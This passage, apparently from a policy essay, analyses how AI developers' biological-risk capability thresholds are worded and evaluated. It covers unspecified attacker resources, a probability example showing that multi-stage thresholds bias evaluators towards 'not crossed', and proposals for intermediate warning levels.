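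| Infrastructure | not stated | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| Money | not stated | millions of dollars | "well-resourced" | low to medium resources |
| Time | not stated | not stated | not stated | not stated |

None of the four thresholds specifies what laboratory the attackers have or how long they can work, not even Anthropic's reworded threshold, which is the most complete. Sceptics consider these details among the most important, and the time available also affects how many tries a realistic test should allow.

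Fixing the description of the attacker before testing would also make changes like the one in May 2026 easier to interpret. Anthropic published the Opus 4.8 system card two days after the new wording took effect, so presumably much of the testing was done under the old wording. Under Zhang's approach, Anthropic would report the result for the attacker it described before testing, and could then add the result for the newly described attacker.

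In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on prespecified evaluations because they might miss new risks or be stricter than the threshold required, and because its most accurate tests kept changing. These are good reasons not to commit to a particular test a year ahead, but they count less against Zhang's proposal, which specifies the attacker and leaves evaluators free to choose better tests.

A harder problem is the number of possible types of attacker. Even with only three levels for each of the six attributes, there would be 3⁶ = 729 combinations. No developer could test them all, and its choice of which to test could determine the conclusion. The method also does not settle how much risk is acceptable. It would make results much easier to interpret and compare, but developers would still have to decide which attackers matter, and they would have to do so earlier and in public.

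### Warning levels between the thresholds

Finding that a model has crossed a threshold can take more evidence than finding that it has not. More specific wording can make this problem worse, and a further proposal responds to it. CB-2 describes an end state in which a team uses the model to get all the way from designing a new agent to deploying it. Evaluators need evidence about the whole process to find that a model has crossed this threshold, but they can find that it has not by pointing to a single stage where the model falls short or the evidence runs out.

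A small calculation shows how strong this tilt can be. Suppose that there are four stages, that evaluators are 80 per cent confident that the model is good enough at each, and that their doubts about the stages are independent. Then

confidence that it is good enough at all four = 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 41%.

They would conclude that the model has probably not crossed the threshold, even though they think it is probably good enough at each stage. A model that does well at one stage is more likely to do well at the next, so the real probability that it is good enough at all of them would be higher than their figure, but it could not exceed 80 per cent. The effect grows with the number of stages in the threshold. It can happen without bad faith, and some stage will always be uncertain because nobody can ethically test the whole process.

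The argument is weaker where the missing stage would stop the attacker, because "not crossed" is then the right answer. But the attackers in CB-2 have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, so evaluators need to show that such a team could not supply the missing ability itself, not just that the model lacks it. The bias towards "not crossed" also depends on the burden of proof. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the company had to show that a model was below the threshold, so uncertainty about a stage counted against it. With Mythos 5.1, Anthropic acknowledged "some uncertainty" but still placed the model below CB-2.

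Supporters of warning levels would keep thresholds like CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and add levels between them, each tied to a particular obstacle. A level might depend on how much faster trained biologists finish a safe version of a difficult task with the model, or on how often an expert has to correct the model's work. The developer would decide beforehand which results require which extra protections. Evidence about one stage would then be enough to require action, and a developer that wanted to do nothing would have to explain why.

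Evaluators could measure these things, which is a great advantage because they can never observe the end state. But removing one obstacle may not change the danger if another still stops everyone, so warning levels for single obstacles would produce more false alarms than a threshold for the whole process. Someone also has to choose the obstacles and decide how much improvement is too much. Publishing details of the chosen obstacles could help attackers, so outside auditors might have to check some of the levels in private. Few of the necessary trials with trained biologists have been run so far.

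Anthropic already has some material for more specific thresholds. Its cutoffs for "notable" results, such as beating three-quarters of the participants on the RNA task, are much easier to apply than CB-2, but the company attaches no particular safeguard to them. It also blocked almost all biology questions on Fable 5 without a published rule requiring it to. If Anthropic had committed in advance to that block for any model that significantly helps well-resourced attackers, readers would know what evidence it needs to lift the block.
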